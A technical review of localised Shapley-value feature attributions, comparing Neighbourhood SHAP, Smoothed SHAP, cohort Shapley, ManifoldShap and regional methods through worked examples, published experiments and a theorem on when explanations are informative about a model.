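Instead of settling on one σ, a user can look at many. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) rejects the assumption that there is a single right level of locality and proposes examining a range. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues likewise recommend plotting the scores of the standardised features for σ from 0 to 3m, where m is the number of features. Such a plot needs no extra queries to the model. For the jump function at (0.5, 2), it would pass through these values:

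| σ | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Feature 1's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.98 | 46% |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.96 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 3.75 | 3.75 | 50% |

Feature 1 starts to matter between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, when the neighbourhood begins to reach the jump half a unit away. This is close to what someone asking about behaviour near x wants to know, and it can only be seen by comparing rows.

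The plot can also show comparisons that are not visible at either end of the range. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the score is zero in the limit of small σ. It is also zero for ordinary SHAP, because 1 is the population average of x². Between these extremes, the score rises to 0.25 at σ = 1.41.

The proposed range extends too far when there are many features. With ten features it runs to σ = 30, but the scores of a linear model with standard normal features are within about 5% of their final values at σ = 6. On a linear axis, four-fifths of the plot would be almost flat. A logarithmic axis would leave more room for the narrow widths, where most of the change happens.

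Comparing widths also requires rescaling the scores, because they all shrink with σ. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, as in the last column of the table, is safer than dividing by their standard deviation, which is zero in the bottom row because both features score 3.75.

Rescaling can mislead because it makes scores that have almost vanished look as large as any others, and at narrow widths those scores are also the noisiest. One feature's line can also move only because another feature's score has changed. A careful plot would therefore show the unscaled total and the effective sample size at each width next to the rescaled scores. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also advise comparing histograms of the reference data with and without the weights, so that the user can see which data make up the neighbourhood.

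That check matters because σ helps define the question. A user can judge whether the people counted as neighbours are similar in the ways that matter, which no formula can determine. Statistics can show whether the data contain enough similar people to answer the question.

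## Other ways to make additive attributions local

Neighbourhood SHAP compares x with nearby individuals instead of the whole population. Other methods average the explanations of nearby inputs, let the user pick the comparison group, narrow that group feature by feature, or confine the model's inputs to part of the input space. These methods measure different things, and some of them can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model never uses.

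### Averaging the scores of nearby inputs

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which keeps the population as the reference but averages the ordinary Shapley values of inputs near x:

smoothed φⱼ(x) = Σ wᵢ φⱼ(zᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|x − zᵢ|²/σ²)

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are individuals drawn from the reference distribution, and the weights wᵢ sum to one. For the jump function, which equals 2x₂² for positive x₁ and −x₂² otherwise, this gives nearly the opposite pattern to Neighbourhood SHAP. The table shows the scores of feature 1 at x = (x₁, 2), with σ = 0.5 for both local methods:

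| x₁ | Ordinary SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.99 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.04 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 3.20 |

Feature 1 has positive ordinary scores to the right of the jump and negative ones to the left, so smoothing largely cancels them near the jump. A low smoothed score can therefore mean that the ordinary scores are unstable around x, even though feature 1 matters there.

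The Smoothed SHAP scores sum to the neighbourhood average minus the population average. Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP has the same total but can divide it differently. At x₁ = 0.1, Smoothed SHAP gives 0.67 to feature 1 and 1.49 to feature 2, while Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP gives them −0.56 and 2.72.

Smoothed SHAP approaches ordinary SHAP as σ shrinks, and the average Shapley value over the whole population as σ grows. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) points out that this average is zero for every feature. A feature's contribution to the difference between two people's outputs changes sign when the two people swap places, so the contributions cancel over all pairs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe the average as a common global measure of importance, but a useful global measure has to average absolute or squared scores instead.

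### When x is a noisy measurement

Smoothed SHAP makes most sense if x is an imprecise measurement of the input the user cares about. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a fitness model that uses a person's weight, which varies during the day and unreliable scales may mismeasure. If the error is normal with standard deviation σ/√2, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the true input as the population density times the kernel. This is the neighbourhood distribution, so the smoothed score is the expected Shapley value of the true input.

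In their supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues run a simulation with f(x) = x, a standard normal true value and a standard normal error. Smoothing with σ = √2 halves every score, which reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5.

Each feature can have its own bandwidth, which is near zero for features that rarely contain errors, such as age or season. In tests on bike rentals, the researchers replaced hourly humidity with its daily average, and smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the Shapley values by only 1.4%. When they added noise to the humidity instead, the reduction was 2.2%. For an income model given only a person's age group, the reduction was about 19%. The benefit seems to depend heavily on which measurement is imprecise.

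The user has to choose the bandwidths and the distance. A feature that f does not depend on still scores zero if the underlying scores are marginal Shapley values, since an average of zeros is zero.

### Bias and stability

If x is exact, smoothing introduces a bias. The expansion used for narrow neighbourhoods in the previous section gives

smoothed φⱼ − φⱼ ≈ (σ²/2) Σₖ [ ∂ₖφⱼ · ∂ₖ log r + ½ ∂ₖₖφⱼ ]

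where ∂ₖ and ∂ₖₖ are the slope and curvature in feature k, and r is the density of the data. The more the Shapley values curve around x, the more smoothing distorts them. The supplement's formula contains only this curvature term, which is incomplete unless the density is flat at x. For f(x) = x with standard normal data, the Shapley values have no curvature, yet at σ = 0.5 the smoothed score is only 8/9 of the ordinary one.

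In return, the explanation becomes more stable. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state that smoothed scores have a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a score can change per unit of change in x, and that this limit falls as σ grows. Their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to 2.

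A direct argument gives a valid bound. Differentiating the weights gives

gradient of smoothed φⱼ = (2/σ²) Σ wᵢ φⱼ(zᵢ)(zᵢ − z̄)

where z̄ is the weighted average of the zᵢ. The sum is the weighted covariance between the individuals' scores and their positions. In any direction, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a quantity confined to a range of length R has a standard deviation of at most R/2. Let R be the range of feature j's Shapley values among the reference individuals, and D the largest distance between any two of those individuals. The covariance is then at most RD/4, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

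RD/(2σ²)

Doubling σ cuts this bound to a quarter. No smaller bound holds in general, because two individuals at distance D, with scores R apart, attain it at the point halfway between them. The bound says nothing about accuracy, though. (A later section covers a theorem that links stable Shapley values to local additivity.)

### Choosing a contrast group

Merrick and Taly let the user's question determine the comparison group. The explanation averages the same single-reference scores as in the decomposition of Neighbourhood SHAP. For a reference individual r, their value function is

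v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest) − f(r)

The resulting scores sum to f(x) − f(r). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treats such scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", whereas ordinary SHAP scores answer "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?"

The choice of contrast group can determine which feature gets the credit. At (0.1, 2), the jump function returns 8. If the user asks why the output is 8 rather than 2, and the references have a positive x₁ and an x₂ of 1 or −1, feature 2 scores 6 and feature 1 scores 0. If the user asks why the output is 8 rather than −4, and the references have a negative x₁ and an x₂ of 2 or −2, feature 1 scores 12 and feature 2 scores 0. Neither answer would change if x₁ were 100, so an explanation based on a contrast group need not be local in the sense of describing behaviour near x. Restricting the group to similar individuals,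 such as accepted loan applicants who resemble the rejected one, can make it local.

If the user has no group of references in mind, Merrick and Taly suggest computing the scores against each reference separately and clustering the references that give similar scores. For the well-educated person with a low income prediction, education scored −0.01 and capital gain −0.03 against the whole population. Education scored −0.47 against one cluster, which held 2.1% of the references, and capital gain scored −0.70 against another, which held 4.4%.

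These clusters show comparisons that are lost in the average, but not which comparison matters to the user. The user still has to choose a group, or at least the number of clusters. Features that f doesn't depend on score zero whatever the user chooses.

### Narrowing a cohort

All the methods so far query f on hybrids of x and other individuals, some of which could not exist. Mase and colleagues give the example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic pressure. Their method, cohort Shapley, avoids hybrids by using only individuals in the data. Let C(S) be the cohort of individuals who are similar to x on every feature in S, whatever their other features. The value function is

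v(S) = average of f over C(S)

The cohort is the whole dataset when S contains no features. Each added feature removes the individuals who differ from x on it, and a feature scores highly if removing them changes the average prediction a lot. Cohort Shapley measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. The scores sum to the average prediction over the final cohort minus the population average. The sum equals f(x) minus the population average if nobody else resembles x on every feature.

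The user has to decide what counts as similar. Mase and colleagues, in an analysis of 1,045 Titanic passengers, required an exact match on features such as sex and class but allowed age and fare to differ by up to a tenth of their range. These thresholds matter near a jump. If values within 0.5 of each other count as similar, feature 1 of the jump function scores 0.62 at (0.1, 2) and 3.36 at (2, 2). At (0.1, 2), the similar individuals lie on both sides of the jump, so knowing that x₁ is about 0.1 reveals little about the output. As with Smoothed SHAP, the score is lowest where a small change in x₁ could have the largest effect.

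Using a model of house prices in 506 Boston areas, Mase and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values that use the average input as the baseline. For one area, crime had the largest baseline score but one of the smallest cohort scores. They attribute the large score to a hybrid input unlike any real area, for which the model's prediction was probably unreliable.

The share of land zoned for large lots showed the opposite pattern. The model used this feature little or not at all, and its baseline score was zero, but its cohort score was among the highest. Areas with more large lots tend to have fewer lower-status residents, and the model does use that feature. So cohort Shapley can give credit to an unused feature, even one that was missing from the training data. In the men-only hiring model, with exact matching, lifting gets a score of 0.05, as it does under the conditional reference.

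Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage for detecting redlining, where a lender disadvantages a group through features correlated with membership in it. They rightly add that a high score for a protected feature does not prove redlining. The score shows that the feature predicts the model's output, but an investigator would still have to find out why.

### Staying where the data are

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the hybrids but discard the unrealistic ones. Let A be the set of allowed inputs, usually an estimate of the data manifold, the part of the input space where real data lie. With a marginal reference, their method, ManifoldShap, has the value function

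v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X*_rest) | (x_S, X*_rest) is in A ]

It measures the same thing as marginal SHAP, except that the model's outputs outside A don't affect it. If two models differ by at most δ on A, their values of v(S) differ by at most δ for every S, and their scores differ by at most 2δ. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other way of filling in absent features stays closer to the original reference distribution, in total variation, without depending on the model outside A.

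The drawback is that ManifoldShap can give credit to features the model doesn't use. For example, the men-only hiring model ignores lifting, but for a man who lifts well, lifting scores 0.05, the same as sex. No woman in the data lifts well, so A excludes that combination, and ManifoldShap discards every draw of a woman when only lifting is kept. An unused feature is sure to score zero only if A is a box that places no restriction on that feature.

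Taufiq and colleagues defend such scores by considering a second model that equals f on A and is zero outside it. The two models are indistinguishable on realistic inputs, but the second depends on every feature that helps determine whether an input is in A. This argument is reasonable for a user who cares only about realistic inputs, but an auditor who can query f on other inputs can tell the models apart and may want to know that f itself ignores lifting.

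One experiment tested the trade-off on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature higher for 4% of 500 inputs, compared with over 30% for conditional Shapley values and none for marginal ones. After the model was altered outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data, the unused feature ranked higher for about 10% of inputs with ManifoldShap and over 50% with marginal Shapley values.

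In another test, on COMPAS records of criminal defendants, Taufiq and colleagues built a model that used only race on realistic inputs and two unrelated columns on all others. Marginal SHAP ranked an unrelated column first more often than it ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never put an unrelated column first.

The results depend on A, which the user must choose, for instance by setting a minimum density and estimating where the data density exceeds it. A larger A brings the scores closer to marginal SHAP but offers less protection. Even a perfect estimate of the manifold does not make the scores describe the model's behaviour near x, because realistic inputs can be far from x. The construction behind Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem can still work if it changes the model only on those distant realistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues allow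 A to be any region of interest, so a user could choose a small box around x. ManifoldShap would then amount to Neighbourhood SHAP with equal weights inside the box and zero weight outside.

### Splitting the input space into regions

A region can also be defined by the model's own structure. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which looks for regions where f is nearly additive, meaning that each feature has about the same effect on everyone in the region.

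To measure this, GADGET takes an individual i and a feature j, and sets j to a value t. Let hᵢ(t) be the resulting output minus i's average output over all values of j in the region. If f is additive, hᵢ is the same for everyone. The loss for region B is therefore

Σ [ hᵢ(t) − average of h(t) in B ]²

where the sum is over the individuals in B. GADGET adds up this loss over several values of t and all the features of interest. It tries every available split of the region in two, keeps the one with the lowest total loss, and repeats the process on each part.

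In one simulation, the outcome was x₃ plus 3x₁ when x₃ was positive, and x₃ minus 3x₁ otherwise, with a little noise. A neural network learned this from 500 cases. The average effect of x₁ across all of them was almost flat because the two slopes cancelled. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of x₁.

Hᵢ can also be a Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved. For positive x₃, the ordinary Shapley value of x₁ in the noise-free function is 1.5x₁. It becomes 3x₁, which matches the true slope, when recalculated with references from the region only. Herbinger and colleagues describe a faster version that skips this recalculation, but it is less likely to detect interactions among many features.

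For the jump function, the best split is at x₁ = 0. To its right, f is 2x₂², so feature 1 scores 0 everywhere and feature 2 scores 6 when x₂ = 2. The rule "x₁ > 0" contains the information that ordinary SHAP put into feature 1's score. A user who sees only the scores would miss that information, and the rule alone does not show that x₁ = 0.05 is closer to the boundary than x₁ = 2.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits reduce the loss to zero, provided that GADGET may split on every feature involved in the interactions. This may take a great many regions. For f(x) = x₁x₂, no box of positive width is exactly additive, so more splits improve the fit but lengthen the explanation. The user has to decide which features to explain, which to split on, and when to stop. To help choose features, they provide a test that retrains the model on shuffled outcomes and checks whether the original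 model shows more interaction than the retrained ones.

Marginal Shapley values computed with a fixed set of references within each region assign zero to any feature the model does not use. Such a feature may still appear in the rule that defines the region if it is correlated with a feature that interacts with others.

Regional methods have continued to develop in 2026. Amoukou and Brunel present regional explanations as a bridge between local and global importance. *GRANITE* extends the idea to many attribution methods by restricting all their reference distributions to the same region. A method that uses a single baseline input needs a separate decision about that baseline, which may lie outside the region. Because the regions do not overlap, two almost identical applicants on either side of a split have different comparison groups and may get quite different attribution scores, even where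 f is smooth. Distance-based weights avoid this sudden change, but then no short rule describes each applicant's comparison group.

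## How neighbourhood attributions performed in experiments

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested Neighbourhood SHAP in 2021 on public datasets, including records of bike rentals, house prices around Boston and incomes from the US census. Most of the models were boosted trees.

### Scores that change sign

In two of the examples, a feature's score changes sign when the comparison is with close neighbours instead of the whole population.

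| | Bike rentals | Boston house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Temperature | Share of lower-status residents |
| Value in x | 0.82 (normalised) | 18.76% |
| Score, whole population | Positive | Negative |
| Score, narrow neighbourhood | Negative | Positive |
| Correlation with outcome, all records | +0.47 | −0.76 |
| Correlation with outcome, similar values only | −0.08 | +0.15 |

"Similar values" means temperatures within 0.05 of 0.82, or shares of lower-status residents within one percentage point of 18.76%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues conclude that warmth generally increases rentals but the effect reverses on very hot days. They also conclude that among similar dwellings, a larger share of lower-status residents does not reduce the price as it does elsewhere.

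Both reversals are plausible, but the correlations support them only weakly. The correlations describe observed outcomes, while the scores describe the models, whose predictions were far off in these two cases. According to the supplement by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, the bike model predicted 110.7 rentals for an hour that had 218, and the Boston model predicted a price of $16,400 where the true price was $23,200. A correlation also doesn't hold the other features fixed, so the hottest hours may differ from slightly cooler ones in season or time of day. Changing only the temperature in this one record and querying the model again would have been a more direct test.

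The nearby correlations are also small. A correlation of −0.08 means that temperature accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rentals among those hours. A correlation of +0.15 would need about 170 dwellings to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Boston data have only 506, and the share of lower-status residents varies by more than 30 points, so a band two points wide is unlikely to contain that many.

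Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary scores of nearby inputs, also reversed some signs. For a 43-year-old in the census data, ordinary SHAP gave age a positive score and education a negative one. Smoothing with a bandwidth above 1 reversed both signs. The reversal is a useful warning that people much like this one get quite different explanations, but it doesn't show which explanation is better.

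### A case with a known answer

A simulation in the supplement allows a stricter check because we can calculate the correct scores. The output is x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and zero otherwise. All three features are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and each equals 1.001 in the instance being explained. The first three columns below are the published averages over ten runs, with σ = 0.5 for Neighbourhood SHAP. The last column follows from the definition of Neighbourhood SHAP with the same σ.

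| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP, published | Neighbourhood SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| x₂ | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.125 |
| x₃ | 0.624 | 0.819 | 0.079 | 0.002 |

About half of the neighbours have an x₁ above 1, and about half have an x₂ above 1, so for a quarter of them neither value is above 1 and the output is zero. That is why the first two features score 0.125 each. The neighbours' x₃ averages almost exactly 1.001, so feature 3 scores almost zero, although the output rises one for one with x₃.

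The published scores for ordinary SHAP are close to their exact values of 0.094, 0.094 and 0.813, but those for Neighbourhood SHAP are not. The Neighbourhood SHAP scores make the three features look about equally important, which the method would not do with enough data. Features 1 and 2 should also have equal scores, since they have the same value and the model treats them identically. Sampling noise is the likely cause of these discrepancies, because at this neighbourhood width the effective sample size is only about 3% of the number of reference individuals.

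### Mixing two real records

Kernel SHAP queries the model on inputs that combine features from two real records, but the combination may be impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant aged 35, whose life stage is recorded as "middle". When Kernel SHAP keeps the applicant's age and takes the other features from a 63-year-old, it queries the model about a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Life stage got the highest score of any feature, 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations consistent with the rule that age determines life stage, the score for life stage fell to zero and age had the highest score.

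A narrow neighbourhood reduces the problem because it keeps the model's inputs close to at least one real record, x. Every feature of the mixture comes from either x or the neighbour, so the mixture is never further from x than the neighbour is.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a ring. Suppose the ring has a radius of 1 and x is (0.71, 0.71). Replacing x's second feature with that of the point (0, 1) gives (0.71, 1), which is off the ring at 1.22 from the centre. Using a neighbour at (0.64, 0.77) instead gives (0.71, 0.77), which is 1.04 from the centre.

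They then trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model to tell real records from mixtures, repeating this ten times on each of four datasets. The classifiers did worse as the neighbourhood narrowed, and at small bandwidths they could not tell the two apart. In a test on ten individuals from the COMPAS criminal records, neighbourhood scores were also harder to manipulate than Kernel SHAP scores.

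The classifier result confirms that the method behaves as its design implies, but a different result would have been unlikely. As σ shrinks, each mixture turns into a copy of x, and no classifier can distinguish a copy of a real record from a real record. Meanwhile, the scores of a smooth model approach zero. So the useful question is whether some width makes the mixtures look real while the scores still contain information, and the answer probably varies by dataset.

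Weighting by closeness also can't enforce an exact rule. In an example by Lee and colleagues, one applicant is 54 with the life stage "middle", and another is 63 and "older". If two different categories count as one unit apart, the invalid combination of 54 and "older" gets at most 2% of the full weight at σ = 0.5, but up to 37% at σ = 1. Lee and colleagues instead read such rules from the database and exclude every combination that breaks them. In controlled tests, their method identified the dominant feature where Kernel SHAP, conditional Shapley values and the ManifoldShap method of Taufiq and colleagues did not. The tests did not include Neighbourhood SHAP. Excluding these combinations may hide a model's direct use of the life-stage column, which an auditor may want to know about.

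### Predicting nearby outputs

Shapley scores can also be used to predict a model's output, by adding the scores of the features that a coalition keeps to the average output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used this method to estimate an XGBoost model's outputs on mixtures of records. They averaged the squared errors over 400 runs, using an exponential kernel to give more weight to errors near the instance. They count four datasets, though two are versions of the bike data, one with ten features and one with four. Scores from narrow neighbourhoods predicted nearby outputs significantly better than scores from wide ones. The advantage was larger with fewer features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance in many dimensions.

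This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the kernel that weights the errors has the same form as the kernel that defines the scores. When the coalition keeps no features, the predictor is just the baseline, and its expected squared error is

spread of the neighbours' outputs + (neighbourhood average − baseline)²

Neighbourhood SHAP uses the neighbourhood average as its baseline, so the second term of the error, the squared gap between the baseline and that average, is zero. The jump function equals 2x₂² for positive x₁ and −x₂² otherwise. At (2, 2) with σ = 0.5, its neighbourhood average is 6.54, its variance in the neighbourhood is 5.7, and its population average is 0.5. Before any feature scores are added, the error is therefore 5.7 with the neighbourhood baseline and about 42 with the population baseline.

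A user could get much of this gain by predicting the neighbourhood average for everybody, without explaining anything. A fairer test would have compared the scores with that constant prediction.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that changing how numerical features were binned altered LIME's attributions, while the fit of its local surrogate stayed essentially constant. Even a low local error would therefore not confirm the individual scores.

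### Erasing pixels and features

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also explained why a neural network classified images of handwritten digits as 8, using 100 images of 3s and 8s as the reference set. They applied neighbourhood weights to DeepSHAP, which is related to Kernel SHAP but faster. DeepSHAP uses the network's gradients, so this was not a black-box test. Ordinary DeepSHAP produced blurry explanations, while the neighbourhood version concentrated the largest scores near the pen strokes. They think this is because the neighbourhood version compares each digit with others that have similar strokes.

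To check the scores, they erased the pixels that the explanations marked as counting against a 3, and measured how far the network's prediction moved towards 3. Over 100 images, the prediction moved further with the neighbourhood version than with ordinary DeepSHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is disappointing because they had tuned the method's bandwidth for this purpose on other images. They also ended up with a wide neighbourhood, the second widest of the six they tried.

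Sharp pictures are not much of an argument for an attribution method. LIME gave the sharpest pictures, which the experimenters attribute to having divided the images into as many segments as possible.

The experiments on tabular data involved replacing the 20% of features with the largest scores, retraining the model, and recording the absolute change in its test performance. A larger change suggests that the high-scoring features matter. Features were replaced by either the average over all records or a local average that gave more weight to similar records. Performance means accuracy for the census data and R² for the other two datasets.

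| Dataset | Replacement | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Local average | 0.276 | 0.364 | 0.233 |
| Census income | Overall average | 0.098 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| Bike rentals | Local average | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.391 |
| Bike rentals | Overall average | 0.189 | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| Boston house prices | Local average | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.177 |
| Boston house prices | Overall average | 0.154 | 0.320 | 0.399 |

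Neighbourhood SHAP beat ordinary SHAP in all six rows of the table, the best quantitative result in its favour. But the table has no margins of error, and the gap is small in two rows. On every dataset, the best method also changes with what replaces the erased features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that this is a general weakness of such tests, because rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on the replacement.

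### Evidence since 2021

There is very little independent evidence about Neighbourhood SHAP itself. The later studies that come closest to it tested related methods.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* found that choosing background cases that resemble the anomaly reduced the variability of SHAP's explanations by about 38% on average over five datasets and ten kinds of model. This helps in practice because an engineer who runs the same explanation twice wants the same answer. But stable explanations can still be wrong, and the scores may vary less simply because similar background cases differ less from one another.

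Zhao and colleagues got more mixed results with their geographic version. Comparing each community with its surroundings removed a bias that had inflated the scores of communities with high predictions, but it also added so much noise that plots of the individual scores looked disordered. The researchers had to group communities by degree of urbanisation to see a pattern. The scores clustered on the map 66% less than the features did, which they took as a sign that the causes of flood resilience vary from place to place. Some of that difference probably comes from the method itself, because subtracting a local average removes whatever neighbouring communities have in common.

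Amoukou and Brunel tested a different kind of localisation on models where they knew which features mattered at each input. In the simplest model, the output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most zero and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. They checked how often the two features with the largest scores, excluding x₆, were the two being added. SHAP was right 41% of the time and LIME 53%. Their own method measures how much worse predictions get without a feature, averaged over a group of similar cases. It was right 89% of the time when they grouped cases by their inputs, and 97% when they grouped them by which features mattered.

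This supports comparing an input with similar ones, but suggests that distance between inputs is not the best measure of similarity. Neighbourhood SHAP might still do badly on this test, because the features are evenly spread and the model is linear on each side of the switch. Away from the edges, a narrow neighbourhood therefore gives every feature a score near zero, including the two the model is using.

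The "empirical" option in the shapr package looks similar to Neighbourhood SHAP, but it approximates a conditional reference distribution, not a neighbourhood of x. As Jullum and colleagues describe it, the option weights training records by their distance from x in the features that the coalition keeps. To get Neighbourhood SHAP, a user can compute marginal SHAP scores against one reference individual at a time and average them with kernel weights based on all the features.

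The 2021 experiments involved no users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study of eight Shapley variants, in which 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. Neighbourhood SHAP was not among the variants, but the conditional variant gave nearby records more weight when drawing replacement values. No variant reliably made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. The conditional variant raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but did not change the odds of a correct decision.

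The study also compared participants' ratings with standard automatic measures, including deletion tests and sparsity (how concentrated the scores are on a few features). None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when explanations were sparser. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report sparser scores as one benefit of Neighbourhood SHAP.

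## How much one explanation can reveal about a model

Someone who receives a prediction and an explanation often wants to know about other inputs, such as whether their credit score would change if their income rose. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. In the November 2026 version of their work, they prove a form of this conjecture for tabular data by comparing what a user knows before and after seeing the explanation.

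### Which models are still possible

Let F be the class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. Once the user sees the prediction f(x), only the models in F with the same output at x remain. The explanation narrows these down to the models that also have the same explanation at x.

Nearly every explanation rules out some model, so ruling out models does not by itself make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues therefore consider a random sample of inputs and every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give on it. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the choice of sample, it rules out at least one combination that the prediction had left possible. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

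Suppose the user knows that f is a straight line in one feature and that f(2) = 5. The output at 3 could be anything. If the explanation gives a slope of 4, the output at 3 must be 9, so the explanation is informative. It would have been uninformative if the user had already known the slope.

The gradient of a shallow decision tree is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at x rules out only trees that split exactly at x, and moving such a split slightly leaves all the outputs on the sample unchanged. So the gradient excludes some trees but is still uninformative.

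Informativeness is a low standard, because an explanation meets it even if it restricts the model's outputs only in a tiny region around x. Günther and colleagues therefore treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Gradients

Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. To prove this, we take any function g in the class with the same output as f at x, and draw a random sample of inputs. With probability 1, no sampled input is exactly x, so some small ball around x contains no sampled inputs. We can then build a function that equals f in the middle of the ball, equals g outside it, and changes smoothly in between. This function has the same gradient as f at x and the same outputs as g on the whole sample, so learning the gradient at x, in addition to the output there, does not narrow down the possible outputs on the sample.

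Limiting how steep the functions can be does not help, because the slope can still change abruptly. The published proof for this case needs a small repair. It adds a tiny, rapid sine wave to g, but if f has a slope of 1 at x and g has a slope of −1, the wave produces slopes close to −3, which may exceed the limit. A wave with short rises and long, gentle falls avoids this, so the theorem still holds.

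Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the slope cannot change by more than β per unit of distance. For one feature and a step of length t,

|f(x + t) − f(x) − f′(x)t| ≤ βt²/2

If the slope is 1 and β = 10, an upward step of 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.05 and 0.15, and any upward step shorter than 0.2 must raise the output.

Günther and colleagues also consider functions that may wiggle but stay within ε of a straight line. However small ε is, the gradient at x is uninformative for this class, because a tiny wiggle there can give it any value. Even a user who knows that the model is almost linear would therefore learn nothing from its gradient.

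A line fitted over a wider neighbourhood is less sensitive to the wiggles. If the neighbours are Gaussian with standard deviation s, it follows from the least-squares formula that the wiggles can change the fitted slope by at most about 0.8ε/s. With ε = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the fitted slope is within 0.016 of the underlying line's slope. This is a good reason to prefer a fitted line to a raw gradient when the model may be rough at small scales.

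### Shapley values and deep trees

Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. Every coalition except the empty one keeps at least one feature at its exact value in x, the input being explained. The scores therefore depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share an exact value with x. Because the features are continuous, a random sample will almost surely contain no such input.

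This makes it possible to change the outputs on the sample without changing the Shapley values. We can choose any other tree g that agrees with f at x. We draw a tiny box around each sampled input, so that no box contains an input that shares a value with x, and replace f's outputs inside the boxes with g's. This shifts the average output slightly, so we adjust the outputs in one further box to restore it. The new tree has the same Shapley values as f and the same outputs as g on the sample.

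The result also holds for additive models whose one-feature curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers the height of each curve exactly in an additive model. A curve's height at one point gives no certain information about its height at the next.

The theorem needs one small correction. It limits outputs to between −1 and 1, so only a model that returns 1 everywhere can have an average output of 1, ignoring differences on inputs that have probability zero. In this case, the scores are enough to identify the model.

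Shapley values become informative when the user knows the tree's maximum depth. A tree with K levels has at most 2^K distinct outputs, so a large enough sample can account for all of them, leaving no spare leaf that could be used to correct the average. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the tree has one split. If the tree returns 0 at 0.29 and 1 at 0.31, its average must be between 0.69 and 0.71. By completeness, the user can calculate the true average from the scores and the prediction, and if it is 0.5, this tree is ruled out.

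An explanation can be informative in the theorem's sense and still be almost useless. For example, a known limit of 50 levels satisfies the theorem, but the sample used in the proof would then need about 10¹⁵ inputs.

The assumption of continuous features also matters a great deal. In the men-only hiring model, sex and lifting are both yes-or-no features, and the marginal scores for a man who lifts well are 0.1 for sex and 0 for lifting. A user who knows the mix of applicants, and that every output is 0 or 1, can work out the whole model from these two scores. The scores sum to 0.1, so the average output is 0.9. Among the real applicants, the average is 0.9 only if the output is 1 for all men and 0 for women who lift poorly. The split between the two scores then implies an output of 0 for women who lift well.

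### Certainty and probability

Calling the scores "uninformative" about deep trees also ignores what the user learns only with high probability. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the scores imply an average of 0.99. At most 1% of the population can then have an output of zero or less. A user could confidently predict a positive output for the next applicant, but the scores still count as uninformative under the definition because a deep tree could return −1 on any particular sample. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to such conclusions for future research.

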